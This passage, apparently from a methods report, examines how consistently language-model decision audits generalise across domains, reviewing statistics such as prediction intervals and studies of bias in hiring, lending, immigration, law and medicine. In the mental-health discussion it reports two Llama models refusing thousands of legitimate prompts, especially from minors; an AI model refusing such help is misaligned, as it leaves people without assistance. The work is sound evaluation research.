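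Hiring provides a real example. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen models each screen 24,024 pairs of applicants for about 6,000 US job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. The gap in callback rates (White minus Black) ranged from +2.12 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, to −3.01 for Llama-3.1-8B.

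Applying the formulas to the fourteen published intervals gives a Q of about 473 on 13 degrees of freedom, an I² of 97% and a τ of 0.9 points. The age of GPT-3.5 Turbo does not explain all of this variation, since I² is still 93% when that model is excluded. The next table compares the two averages with the range for a model outside the study.

| Quantity | Estimate (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
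| Fixed-effect average of the fourteen models | −0.5 | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Random-effects average | −0.6 | −1.1 to −0.1 |
| Gap for a new model | −0.6 | −2.7 to +1.5 |

### The prediction interval

The last row of the table is a prediction interval. Its formula combines the variation between settings with the uncertainty about their average:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the random-effects average, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer settings. For the hiring data, t is 2.18, so the half-width is 2.18 × √(0.85 + 0.06), or 2.1 points. Employers can be fairly confident that the average gap across such models slightly favours Black applicants, but they cannot predict the direction of the gap for the next model they buy.

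Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in their conclusions to *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*. They compared systems that label the emotion in social media posts, using ten datasets in five languages. One system, Jev, was not trained on these datasets, while its competitor was trained on each in turn. In the random-effects analysis, Jev scored an average of 1.1 points lower on a 100-point accuracy scale, and the interval for the average difference ran from −7.4 to +5.2. But Jev was 13 points ahead on one dataset and 18 behind on another, and the prediction interval for a new dataset ran from −22 to +20.

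Even a clear average advantage may not carry over. Jev beat a second competitor, trained on other data, by an average of 8.3 points on eight of the datasets. The interval for that average excluded zero, but the prediction interval ran from −13 to +29. Piccolo and colleagues therefore say this advantage holds "on our datasets" and reserve "generalisable to new datasets" for results that also pass the random-effects test.

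A prediction interval depends on two assumptions that audits often violate. The usual formula assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, so it fits poorly if most models have no drift and one has a lot. It also assumes that the new setting is drawn from the same population as the tested ones, so an auditor who tested only domains with clear numerical rules has no statistical basis for predicting what happens in a domain without them.

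### More answers or more domains

Models answer quickly and cheaply, so the easiest way to enlarge an audit is to run the same prompts again. Repeated runs reduce sampling error but not the differences between domains. Suppose an auditor tests three domains in which about 35% of applicants are approved, and true drift varies between domains with a τ of 2 points. The table shows the 95% margin of error for three quantities, assuming the auditor knows τ and the answers are independent.

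| Domains tested | Answers per version in each domain | Average of the tested domains | Average of all such domains | One new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | ±2.4 | ±3.3 | ±5.1 |
| 3 | 10,000 | ±0.8 | ±2.4 | ±4.6 |
| 3 | 100,000 | ±0.2 | ±2.3 | ±4.5 |
| 30 | 1,000 | ±0.8 | ±1.0 | ±4.1 |

Collecting a hundred times as many answers makes the average of the tested domains extremely precise but barely narrows the range for a new domain. Spreading 30,000 answers per version over thirty domains instead of three gives a much better estimate of the average over all such domains. Even so, the range for one new domain can never fall below about ±3.9, because an auditor who knew that average exactly still would not know how far the new domain lies from it. Testing more domains also helps the auditor estimate τ, a benefit the table leaves out. In practice this estimate is necessary, and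 three domains are far too few for it.

Drift can also vary between models, scenarios and wordings of the prompt. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for psychological testing in 1972, splits the total variance among such sources. An auditor first runs a study that crosses the sources (every model with every prompt, for instance) and estimates the variance due to each. The auditor then calculates how precise other designs would be. In a simplified audit with D domains, S scenarios in each, M models and R runs, the variance of the average drift is:

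σ²(domain)/D + σ²(scenario)/DS + σ²(model)/M + σ²(model × domain)/DM + σ²(noise)/DSMR

Only the last term contains R, so repeated runs reduce only the noise. The model × domain term covers cases where particular models behave differently in particular domains, as Llama-3-8B did in immigration.

A large benchmark can give a precise but wrong estimate. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated evaluations whose confidence intervals ignored the choice of prompt and of judge (a model that grades other models' answers). As the number of test items grew, the intervals contained the true value less often, because they narrowed around an estimate that an unrepresentative prompt or judge had shifted.

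Messing also broke down the variance in a safety benchmark where three judges rated 141 responses. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average, and disagreements between judges about particular responses for another 16.7%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise calls running more items "futile" for reducing one component of the error in benchmarks that a language model scores.

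Researchers also have to decide which sources of variation to treat as random. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial with simulated data, Kishore (2026) averages scores over four prompts and three models. The reliability is 0.93 when the models are treated as a sample of all competent models, and 0.98 when the conclusions apply only to those three. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for the narrower claim. Likewise, an audit of lending, triage and grading supports precise claims about those domains, but treating them as a sample of all domains adds the variance between domains, which is hard to estimate from only three. In Kishore's example, the 95% interval for the variance between three models ran from 0.02 to 4.1.

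### A forecast from lending, triage and grading

The drifts in Chun and Elkins's three original domains (−0.5, +0.3 and −0.8) have a mean of −0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.57. If the domains were random draws from a larger population, the 95% range for the estimate in a fourth domain, tested on the same scale, would be:

−0.33 ± 4.30 × 0.57 × √(1 + 1/3), or about −3.2 to +2.5 points

The multiplier is 4.30 rather than the usual 1.96 because three values give only a rough estimate of the spread. They are compatible with a true standard deviation of anywhere from 0.3 to 3.6 points. The range is for a fourth estimate, which would have its own sampling error, and it extends just beyond the equivalence margin of ±3. The three domains alone are therefore not quite enough to establish practical equivalence in a fourth, even on the favourable assumption that they are random draws.

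Chun and Elkins chose domains where institutions already use language models or soon will, where decisions follow explicit criteria and where emotional stories arise naturally, so the domains are not a random sample. The average drift in their immigration cases, +0.8, falls well within the forecast range. But they had screened those cases for definite thresholds too, so the forecast's success provides little evidence about immigration decisions that depend on judgement.

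Chun and Elkins rely on a different statistic for consistency. Across the nine individual cases, they report a Q of 1.09 on 8 degrees of freedom, and therefore an I² of 0%. They note that nine cases give the test little power and that the 95% interval for I² extends to about 65%. That upper limit mainly reflects the number of cases, and the standard formula would give the same one even if Q were 8.

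The nine estimates agree suspiciously closely, with a Q of only 1.09. If the cases had exactly the same true drift and the standard errors were correct, Q would average 8 and would be 1.09 or lower only about 0.2% of the time. If all nine standard errors were equal, this Q would imply that each was about 3.2 points, but the drifts have a standard deviation of only 1.2 points.

The most likely explanation is that the standard errors are too large. The interval for the overall drift is almost exactly what a textbook formula gives for two independent groups of about 7,300 answers, each with a 35% chance of approval. But most of the variation in these answers comes from differences between cases. Models nearly always approve the refinancing application that meets every criterion and nearly always deny the mortgage with the low credit score. Because the same cases appear in both conditions, this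 variation largely cancels out when an auditor compares the conditions, but the formula counts it as noise. Using the same eight models for every estimate could also make the estimates agree more closely than independent ones would.

An I² of 0% is therefore weak evidence that the cases share the same drift. If every standard error were a quarter of its reported size, Q would be sixteen times larger, about 17.4, and I² would be 54%. That reduction is only an illustration, but the interval widths in two of Chun and Elkins's analyses differ by about as much. Their linear mixed model, which accounts for differences between cases and between models, gives an overall drift of −0.3 with an interval from −0.7 to +0.1, about a quarter as wide as the main interval.

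### Did immigration differ?

The interval for the immigration drift is less than a quarter as wide as the interval for the original domains, even though it is based on a third fewer answers. The two analyses evidently measured uncertainty in different ways, and whether the domains appear to differ depends on how one reconciles the two methods.

| Method of comparison | Immigration minus original domains (points) | 95% interval |
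|---|---|---|
| The two main intervals as reported | +0.9 | −0.7 to +2.5 |
| Mixed model for the original domains, main interval for immigration | +1.1 | +0.6 to +1.6 |
| Average of the eight models' own differences | +0.6 | −1.6 to +2.7 |

The 0.9-point gap has a standard error of about 0.8 points under the main intervals, so it could easily be chance. Under the mixed model, the standard error falls to about 0.27 and the gap looks clear. The mixed-model comparison concerns only the models and cases in the study, so the gap could be real for them without being typical of other models.

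The comparison in the last row treats each model as one observation, which is more appropriate for someone who plans to use a different model. Five of the eight models had lower drift in immigration than in the original domains, and three had higher. The average difference is positive mainly because Llama-3-8B's drift rose by 6.1 points. These results therefore do not establish a general difference between the domains.

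The difference for Llama-3-8B is statistically significant, with a standard error of about 2 points and an interval from +2.2 to +10.0. It remains significant after correcting for the fact that it was picked as the largest of eight differences. This is fairly strong evidence that domain matters for at least one model, though the evidence for a general domain effect is weak. An office that knows which model it will use should look at that model's own results in each domain.

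### Heterogeneity in other evaluations

Other evaluations give an idea of how much effects can vary, but most compare models within a single domain. Gao and colleagues studied only hiring, so the τ of 0.9 points measures variation between models in that domain. The same audit shows that a model that is robust to one irrelevant detail may not be robust to another. Claude 3 Haiku had no statistically significant gap between Black and White names, but it called back women 5.8 points more often than men, the largest gender gap among the thirteen models with gender results.

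Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, also varied the model, testing ten from nine vendors. They showed each model short phrases written in a child's style, such as one about a favourite doll or action figure, and asked it to imagine the writer. Two models attributed stereotypically masculine phrases to girls more often than they attributed stereotypically feminine phrases to boys. Three showed the opposite pattern, and five showed no significant difference.

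In a second task, the same models rated on a seven-point scale whether it was acceptable to abuse or torture a man or a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5, which had shown no significant asymmetry with the phrases, gave torture an average rating of 5.44 when the victim was a man and 1.22 when the victim was a woman. DeepSeek V4-Flash, which had shown an asymmetry with the phrases, gave every version the maximum rating of 7. Without a positive control, that is weak evidence that its ratings don't depend on the victim's gender. Neither task is an institutional decision, but the results show that the same model can have no significant effect on one task and a large effect on another.

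Results can also vary with the software around a model. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 64,380 attempts by AI agents to fix software problems. The agents used 126 configurations, each pairing a model with a framework that supplies its tools and workflow. In 47 configurations, runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed, while in 48 the opposite was true. The link between the length of a run and its success also varied, and the framework explained 64% of this variation, compared with 10% for the model family. All the tasks were in software engineering, so the study does not test whether results carry over between domains. But its findings are a reason for an immigration office to test the whole system it plans to use, since a bank may run the same model inside different software.

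Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, varied the domain, but across sciences rather than institutions. They gave GPT-5.2 sixty problems that required inferring hidden quantities from data, such as a cooling rate from temperature readings. The model attempted them once without examples and once after seeing ten example inputs and outputs produced by the same formula.

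| Domain | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with ten examples | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | −15.7 |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | −6.2 |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | +0.2 |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | +1.3 |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | +13.3 |
| Overall | 73.2% | 71.8% | −1.4 |

The method used above for the emotional stories would give a 95% range of about −34 to +31 points for a sixth science, although someone who saw only the overall change might conclude that examples hardly matter. In three other models, the changes in economics and geoscience had the same signs as in GPT-5.2, so the contrast is not specific to that model.

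Average drift can be close to zero because large effects in different domains cancel out. This weakens Chun and Elkins's argument that the average would deviate from zero if robustness were specific to certain domains. In their data, the small drifts in the separate domains are better evidence of robustness than the overall average.

Jang and colleagues attribute the opposite effects to a single process. In all five sciences, examples made the model rely less on known formulas and more on patterns in the numbers. This lowered accuracy in economics, where the formulas had worked well, and raised it in geoscience, where the model had often applied them wrongly. Added text can therefore help in one domain and harm in another even if the model processes it the same way in both, depending on how well the model did without it.

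Results also varied widely between tasks within each domain. In the random-effects analysis of individual tasks, I² was 91% within economics and 95% within geoscience. One geoscience task improved by 74 points while another worsened by 24. Leaving out the two most extreme tasks in each domain reduced the change in geoscience from +13.3 to +4.6 and the change in economics from −15.7 to −9.2. Both changes kept their signs, but estimates of a domain effect from a dozen tasks depended heavily on which tasks the researchers chose, and Chun and Elkins had far fewer cases in each domain.

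A meta-analysis can test whether results differ by domain by treating domain as a moderator, a feature that might explain the differences. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) did this in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, which combines twelve estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The studies are experiments on how well models persuade people, not audits of decisions. Models and human persuaders were about equally effective on average, with a standardised difference of 0.02 and an interval from −0.05 to +0.09, but I², the estimated share of variation between results that is not due to chance, was 76%.

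Domain alone did not explain a significant part of this variation when Hölbling and colleagues tested it (p = 0.34). When they added the type of model and the format of the conversation, models appeared relatively less persuasive on politics than on health (p = 0.008). They warn that this larger analysis may overfit, since it estimates six coefficients from twelve results. All four health estimates also came from single messages, while most of the political ones came from conversations, so the data can hardly separate the effect of the subject from that of the format.

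A meta-analysis of decision audits would have the same problem if its hiring studies mostly varied names and its lending studies mostly varied hardship stories. To estimate the effect of the domain, it would need several audits from each domain, all varying the same kind of detail and preferably testing the same models.

### A margin for immigration

An immigration office could forecast drift precisely and still not know whether the drift was acceptable. Chun and Elkins based their ±3 margin on tolerances from lending, triage and grade appeals. For lending, they cite differences of 4 to 5% in approval rates as the threshold at which a US consumer regulator sees disparate impact. For triage, they cite about 5% disagreement between staff who classify the same patients, and for grade appeals, rounding bands of 2 to 3%. They applied the same margin to immigration without citing any tolerance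 from immigration law or practice.

The three tolerances also measure different things. The lending figure is the closest to drift, because it compares approval rates. Disagreement between triage staff is closer to a flip rate, and a hospital can accept 5% disagreement without accepting a systematic 3-point advantage for patients with moving stories. The grade-rounding tolerance concerns the size of a mark, not the share of appeals that succeed.

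If an office decided 100,000 applications that resembled the test cases and all contained hardship stories, the average immigration drift of 0.8 points would mean 800 more approvals than with neutral text. The interval of +0.4 to +1.1 points would mean 400 to 1,100 more. If only a fifth of the applications contained such stories, the expected increase would be 160. If all contained them and the office used Llama-3-8B, there would be 6,100 more approvals. With most of the other models in the study, the increase would be close to zero.

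Whether 800 changed decisions are negligible depends on the kind of decision. Suppose the office would otherwise refuse 10,000 of the 100,000 applicants. The drift would reduce refusals to 9,200, so 8% of those applicants would be approved because of how they told their story. Others with equally weak applications would still be refused, perhaps because they wrote less movingly or didn't mention their hardships. An extra visa approval and a wrongful removal to a dangerous country also have very different consequences, so an office might reasonably set a narrower margin for one kind of error than for the other.

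An office could set its margin by deciding how many changed decisions it would tolerate. A limit of 1,000 in 100,000 gives a margin of ±1 point, and a limit of 100 gives ±0.1. With an approval rate of 35% and a true drift of zero, an audit needs about 4,300 independent answers per version for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within ±3 points. It needs about 39,000 for ±1 and 3.9 million for ±0.1. At the price Chun and Elkins paid for their main run, the ±1 test would cost about $24 and the ±0.1 test about $2,400. Either test would establish equivalence only for the cases it included.

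## Studies that ran one test across many domains

Estimating how much a model's behaviour varies between domains requires results from many of them, and Chun and Elkins tested only four. Four other studies each cover between five and seventy kinds of decision. They vary a person's stated identity, the prestige of a source, the wording of a fact or the user's way of writing, but none tests hardship stories. They are evidence on whether a model unaffected by those details in one domain is also unaffected by them in others.

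### Seventy decisions with one pattern

The best evidence that findings carry over between domains comes from the oldest of the four studies. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions, each with a paragraph describing one person. Seventeen of the questions concern government and law, including work visas, tourist visas, parole, welfare benefits and public housing. Others concern mortgages, job offers, organ transplants and whether to go on a date. The researchers filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts, and recorded the probability p that Claude 2.0 would answer yes.

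They converted each probability to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and used a mixed model to separate the average effect of a group from its effect in each decision. In simplified form, the log-odds of a yes for a person from group g in decision j are:

a + β(g) + u(j) + u(j, g) + error

Here, a is the overall level for the reference person, a 60-year-old white man, and u(j) is the model's tendency to output yes in decision j. β(g) is the average effect of belonging to group g, and u(j, g) is how far the effect in decision j departs from that average. The sum β(g) + u(j, g) is the group's discrimination score in that decision. If β(g) were +0.5 and the departures had a standard deviation of 0.1, practically every decision would favour the group. If the standard deviation were 1, about three decisions in ten would disfavour it.

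Claude 2.0 was closer to the first case. Across the decisions, the score for Black people was almost always positive, and the score for older people was almost always negative or neutral. Women and non-binary people also received more favourable answers on average. These effects kept the same direction when Tamkin and colleagues rewrote the questions as bulleted lists, in the first person, with typing errors or in emotional language, although the emotional version made them larger. Someone who had seen only the loan questions could have predicted the direction of the effect for visas and parole fairly well.

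The size of the effect on decisions is harder to predict, because the same score produces a different drift at different approval rates.

| Approval rate for the reference person | Approval rate with a score of +1 | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | +13 points |
| 50% | 73% | +23 points |
| 95% | 98% | +3 points |

A lender that approves nearly everyone could find a drift within a ±3-point margin, and an immigration office could find one of more than 20 points, even if the score were identical in both.

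The design also made a consistent pattern across decisions more likely. One language model wrote all 70 questions from the same instructions, and none has a correct answer, so the questions are more alike than a bank's files and a parole board's. The mixed model also pulls the estimate for each decision towards the average, which makes the decisions look slightly more alike. The results are evidence about open-ended judgements in short invented cases.

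Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, later rejected five of the 70 questions. Two were about whether to block a caller or suspend an account, so a yes harms the person. In another, the race was the patient's but the gender was the therapist's. They also found that other parts of the text changed along with the person's identity, which could account for some of the measured effect.

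They rebuilt 65 scenarios so that only race, gender and the associated grammar varied, and gave them to GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Race and gender still had systematic effects in both models, so the faults in the original questions cannot be the only cause. Tamkin and colleagues had reduced the differences between groups by telling Claude to ignore demographic information. Similar instructions mostly reduced those differences in the rebuilt scenarios too, but they moved the answers further from those the model gave when the prompt contained no race or gender, which a comparison between groups alone would not show. For GPT-4.1, the average distance from those answers grew from 3.85 to 4.64 in log-odds when the prompt said to ignore the information, and to 9.24 when it asked what the model would have decided without it.

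In a second follow-up, *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a person's age, race or gender affects a model's answers more than any small edit does. They ran the original 70 scenarios on two sizes of Llama 3.1. For each change of identity, they also paraphrased the scenario, altering about as many words. The larger model showed a pattern much like Claude's, with a score of +1.00 for Black people and −0.72 for people aged 100. But in the 14 comparisons with the reference person, changing identity never altered the answers significantly more than paraphrasing did, in either model.

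Yang and colleagues note that a result for Llama does not contradict one for Claude 2.0. Their test for these scenarios, like a flip rate, does not measure the direction of changes in the answers. It could therefore miss a consistent advantage for one group if paraphrases moved the answers just as far in both directions. The result is good evidence that much of the movement in individual answers is general sensitivity to wording, and weaker evidence that no group has an advantage.

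Other models show a similar direction of bias. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favoured younger people, women and African Americans, in both English and Dutch, particularly when the prompt stated these attributes outright. This pattern carried over from decision to decision when prompts stated identity, but it did not fully carry over to prompts that conveyed identity through names. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, which used only names, GPT-3.5 Turbo called back White applicants more often than Black ones. Claude 2.0's preferences were also much weaker when it had to infer race and gender from a name, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

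### Ten domains and very few cases

Basu and Chakraborty compared the effects of three kinds of irrelevant detail across domains. Their benchmark, ICE-Guard, contains pairs of short cases from ten domains. The two versions in each pair differ in the person's name, the authority behind a claim (a Harvard study becomes a community college study) or the framing of a fact (95% survived becomes 5% died). The table gives the flip rates for eleven models combined.

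| Domain | Names | Authority | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (investment advice) | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Content moderation | 4.7% | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Insurance | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Healthcare | 0.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Lending | 0.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Criminal justice | 3.7% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Legal case assessment | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Education | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
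| Customer service | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The flip rate for name swaps stayed within the 5% noise baseline in every domain, so an auditor who tested only names would conclude that robustness carries over almost everywhere. But the flip rate for authority swaps was eight times as high in finance as in criminal justice.

The two results are compatible, because a model can ignore names in a domain where it responds to prestige. But much of the second result comes from finance, which had about 51 of the test's 140 flips. Without finance, the average flip rates for authority and framing fall to 3.9% and 3.3%, below the noise baseline. That baseline is an average over ten domains, though. Customer service had no flips for names or authority, so its noise must be well under 5%, and a 4% flip rate there might be a real effect.

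The percentages are also based on few cases. ICE-Guard has 100 vignettes for each combination of domain and swap, but in this test each model answered only ten of them. Eleven models give roughly 110 pairs per combination, and the published intervals treat these pairs as independent. Basu and Chakraborty do not state whether every model answered the same ten vignettes. If the models did, the 24 authority flips in finance could come from two or three vignettes that affected nearly every model.

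Survey statisticians correct for such overlap by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers to each question and ρ is the correlation between them. If eleven models answered the same vignettes with a correlation of 0.5, the 106 usable pairs in finance would count as about 18 independent pairs. The interval for authority flips would widen from 16–32% to about 9–46% in finance and from 1–8% to about 0–22% in criminal justice, so the two ranges would overlap considerably. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but the published intervals are based on a correlation of zero, which is unlikely when models learn from similar text.

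The low figure for criminal justice is doubtful for another reason. Basu and Chakraborty built 300 further pairs of vignettes from the actual charges, ages and prior offences of US defendants. The news organisation ProPublica had collected these records to investigate COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Basu and Chakraborty tested only GPT-5.2 on these pairs.

| Swap | Pairs from real records | Flip rate, GPT-5.2 | 95% interval | Flip rate, invented cases, eleven models |
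|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 200 | 7.5% | 4.6–12.0% | 3.7% |
| Authority | 50 | 14.0% | 7.0–26.2% | 2.8% |
| Framing | 50 | 16.0% | 8.3–28.5% | 1.8% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that their invented cases probably underestimate real bias. The comparison changes both the cases and the models, so it cannot show how much of the difference is due to the records. But GPT-5.2's overall flip rate on the invented cases from all ten domains was 3.7%, slightly below the average, so it is not an unusually sensitive model. An agency that had read only the first table would have ranked criminal justice among the safer domains, but with real charges and criminal histories, at least one model flipped at rates close to those for investment advice.

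### When a fixed rubric decides

Basu and Chakraborty also tried a setup in which the model only sorts the facts into categories, and a short program makes the final decision by applying a fixed rubric to those categories. In lending, for example, the program gives two points for good credit, one for stable employment and one for low debt, and approves any applicant with at least two points.

Having the model choose categories and a program apply a fixed rubric to them reduced flips in seven of nine models, with a median reduction of 49% across all nine. Kimi-K2.5's flip rate fell from 5.5% to zero, Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at 1.3%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%. The rubric always gives the same decision for the same categories, but a change of wording can still change which categories the model chooses. If it moves the debt of an applicant with fair credit and a stable job from low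 to medium, the applicant's score drops from two points to one and the program refuses the loan.

The domains also ranked differently with the rubric. Hiring, which had the second-highest rate of authority flips when models decided freely, had no flips of any kind. Healthcare's flip rate was below 1%. Finance improved but remained at about 10% for both authority and framing. Education went from almost no flips to 12.2% for authority and 16.3% for framing, the highest rates of all. A plausible reason is that the education rubric requires a loose judgement of how well an applicant fits the programme, which a prestigious reference or a favourable phrase could influence.

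Part of the change may come from the sample. The rubric test used up to fifty vignettes per combination instead of ten, and nine models instead of eleven, so the near-zero result for education could reflect ten easy cases. Either explanation weakens the case for relying on the first table. A university that saw a flip rate of 0.0% and then added a rubric as a precaution would have good reason to repeat the audit.

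### Loans and investment advice

The most useful comparison in ICE-Guard is between lending and investment advice, which many people would both classify as finance. Tamkin and colleagues put loans, credit cards, insurance claims and access to bank accounts in a single finance category.

Within finance, models look robust when deciding on loans, but less so when recommending whether to buy, hold or sell a share. Chun and Elkins found a drift of only +0.3 points when loan applicants added hardship stories. In ICE-Guard, loan decisions flipped in fewer than 4% of pairs for every kind of swap, but the same eleven models changed about one share recommendation in five when the authority or framing changed.

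Each of these rates is uncertain because there were few vignettes, but the authority and framing swaps gave the same result on separate sets of cases. Together, they produced flips in about 21% of the investment pairs and 4% of the loan pairs. If the correlation between models was 0.5, as assumed above, the 18-point gap has a 95% interval of about 3 to 33 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be much smaller.

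The two tasks differ in several ways. A credit score and a debt ratio are almost enough to decide whether to approve a loan, but no figure in a company's accounts is enough to decide whether to buy its shares. A share recommendation also has three possible answers, while a loan decision has two. An analyst's record is arguably evidence about a share, so some of the 22.6% may be reasonable updating rather than bias. This objection applies less to the framing result, because those swaps are meant to leave the facts unchanged.

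The label "finance" identifies none of these features. A bank that relied on it would treat an audit of its loan desk as covering its investment desk, which the flip rates suggest would be a mistake. The label "immigration" has the same weakness, because it covers both day-counting rules and judgements of character.

### Models that look fair in medicine and unfair in law

A buyer comparing suppliers needs the ranking of models to carry over from one domain to another. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with twelve datasets from nine application areas, including medicine, law, recruitment, mental health and education. They conclude that bias does not transfer predictably between areas and that no model is fair in all of them.

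For each dataset, Mekky and colleagues took one measure of bias and converted it to a fairness score between 0 and 1, based on how many standard deviations a model was from the average of the eight models. A score of 0.5 means average for this group, and the average score for every dataset is close to 0.5. Readers can use the scores to check whether a ranking carries over between domains, but not whether models are more biased in law than in medicine, because the conversion removes any such difference.

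On the published scores, the ranking of the eight models appears to reverse between the medical and legal tests, and the best model on the medical test is apparently the worst on the legal one. In the medical test, models answered clinical questions that described the patient with different genders and ethnicities. In the legal test, they identified which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a court had found violated in 1,000 real cases. The two sets of scores have a correlation of −0.84, with a 95% interval from −0.97 to −0.32.

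This paradox largely disappears when the legal results are examined more closely. The legal score depends on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, calculated for cases grouped by the applicant's gender, the applicant's age and the state accused. Disparity is the standard deviation of F1 between groups, so lower is fairer. The table averages both over the three groupings.

| Model | Medical fairness | Legal fairness | Legal F1 | Legal disparity | Disparity as share of F1 |
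|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.28 | 62.8 | 6.1 | 9.7% |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.21 | 58.4 | 6.9 | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.64 | 0.40 | 46.8 | 5.0 | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 55.3 | 4.6 | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 63.6 | 5.6 | 8.8% |
| Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.78 | 25.0 | 1.3 | 5.3% |
| Llama 1B | 0.28 | 0.75 | 14.1 | 1.7 | 11.8% |
| Llama 3B | 0.18 | 0.78 | 14.8 | 1.3 | 9.0% |

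The three Llama models appear fair in law because they perform poorly for both groups of states. Accuracy and disparity have a correlation of +0.95, partly because low scores limit how large the disparity can be. Llama 1B's average F1 for the two groups was 12.3, so its disparity could not have exceeded 12.3 even if it had got every case from one group wrong. Claude 4's higher scores allowed a much larger gap, and it scored 67.6 for one group and 49.6 for the other.

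Dividing disparity by F1 makes the models more comparable. The Llama models then range from the fairest of the eight to almost the least fair, and the correlation with medical fairness weakens from −0.84 to −0.30, with an interval from −0.83 to +0.52. Leaving out the Llama models and keeping the original scores gives a similar correlation, −0.40, but five models are too few for a precise estimate. The data don't show that fairness in medicine comes at the expense of fairness in law, and the uncertainty shows why a positive control is needed.

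The legal test also differs from an audit because it compares real cases brought by different people against different states, rather than matched cases. Some groups may have harder cases, so a model that ignored the applicant's age could still be less accurate for older applicants. The medical test does use matched questions, but Llama 1B answered 19.3% of them correctly when there were five options, which is no better than guessing. Changes in its results from one patient description to the next are probably mostly noise.

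Correlations between other pairs of tests show how little the name of a domain explains.

| Pair of tests | Correlation across eight models |
|---|---|
| Medical questions with varied identity, and recruitment | +0.78 |
| Medical questions with varied identity, and medical questions with misleading cues | +0.09 |
| The two mental health tests | +0.10 |
| Recruitment, and European human rights cases | −0.88 |

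The two medical tests did not agree closely, and they varied different things. One changed the patient's identity, and the other added cues such as a common misconception or a patient's own diagnosis. DeepSeek-V3 was above average on the first and by far the worst on the second. The medical identity test agreed much better with the recruitment test (a correlation of +0.78), in which Mekky and colleagues also varied gender and ethnicity. This suggests that the kind of irrelevant detail can matter more than the domain, although the correlation falls to +0.20 without the Llama models. With eight models, a correlation of +0.09 has an interval from about −0.66 to +0.75.

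In one of the mental health tests, two of the Llama models scored poorly largely because they refused thousands of prompts, especially those that described the writer as a minor. Such refusals can harm people who need help, but a single fairness score combines them with a different failure, in which a model judges the same message differently depending on how the writer is described.

Mekky and colleagues also combine the twelve scores into one, counting areas such as medicine and law three times as heavily as areas such as news summaries. They report that this weighting changes the rankings substantially and that GPT-4.1 falls from second place. The published scores do not support this, since GPT-4.1 ranks fifth by both the simple and the weighted average. A more serious problem is that the combined score can hide a model's weakness in the one area a buyer cares about. The second-ranked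 model, o4-mini, has the lowest legal score of the eight.

### One question after thousands of conversations

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) is one of the few cross-domain studies to include an application close to welfare decisions. The researchers asked two open models, Llama3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion), whether a user was eligible for a US government benefit. They also asked about medical symptoms, legal rights, politically charged facts and what starting salary to request. Each application had between 100 and 132 questions.

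Kearney and colleagues placed a real conversation before each question instead of stating the user's identity. The conversations came from PRISM, a collection of 8,011 exchanges between 1,396 people and various language models, with details of each person's age, gender, ethnicity and background. For example, a model might be given a 60-year-old woman's conversation about gardening, then asked about her eligibility for a benefit. They designed the questions so that the answer should not depend on who was asking. They called a model sensitive to an identity on a given question if its answers for that group differed significantly from its answers for a reference group, such as women compared with men.

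Llama3 and Qwen3 were both sensitive in all five applications, but which model was more sensitive depended on the application. Llama3 was more sensitive on medical advice (p ≈ 0.039), while Qwen3 was more sensitive on benefit eligibility and on politically charged facts (p < 0.000001 for both). A welfare office that chose Qwen3 because of its medical results would get the model that is more sensitive on benefit eligibility.

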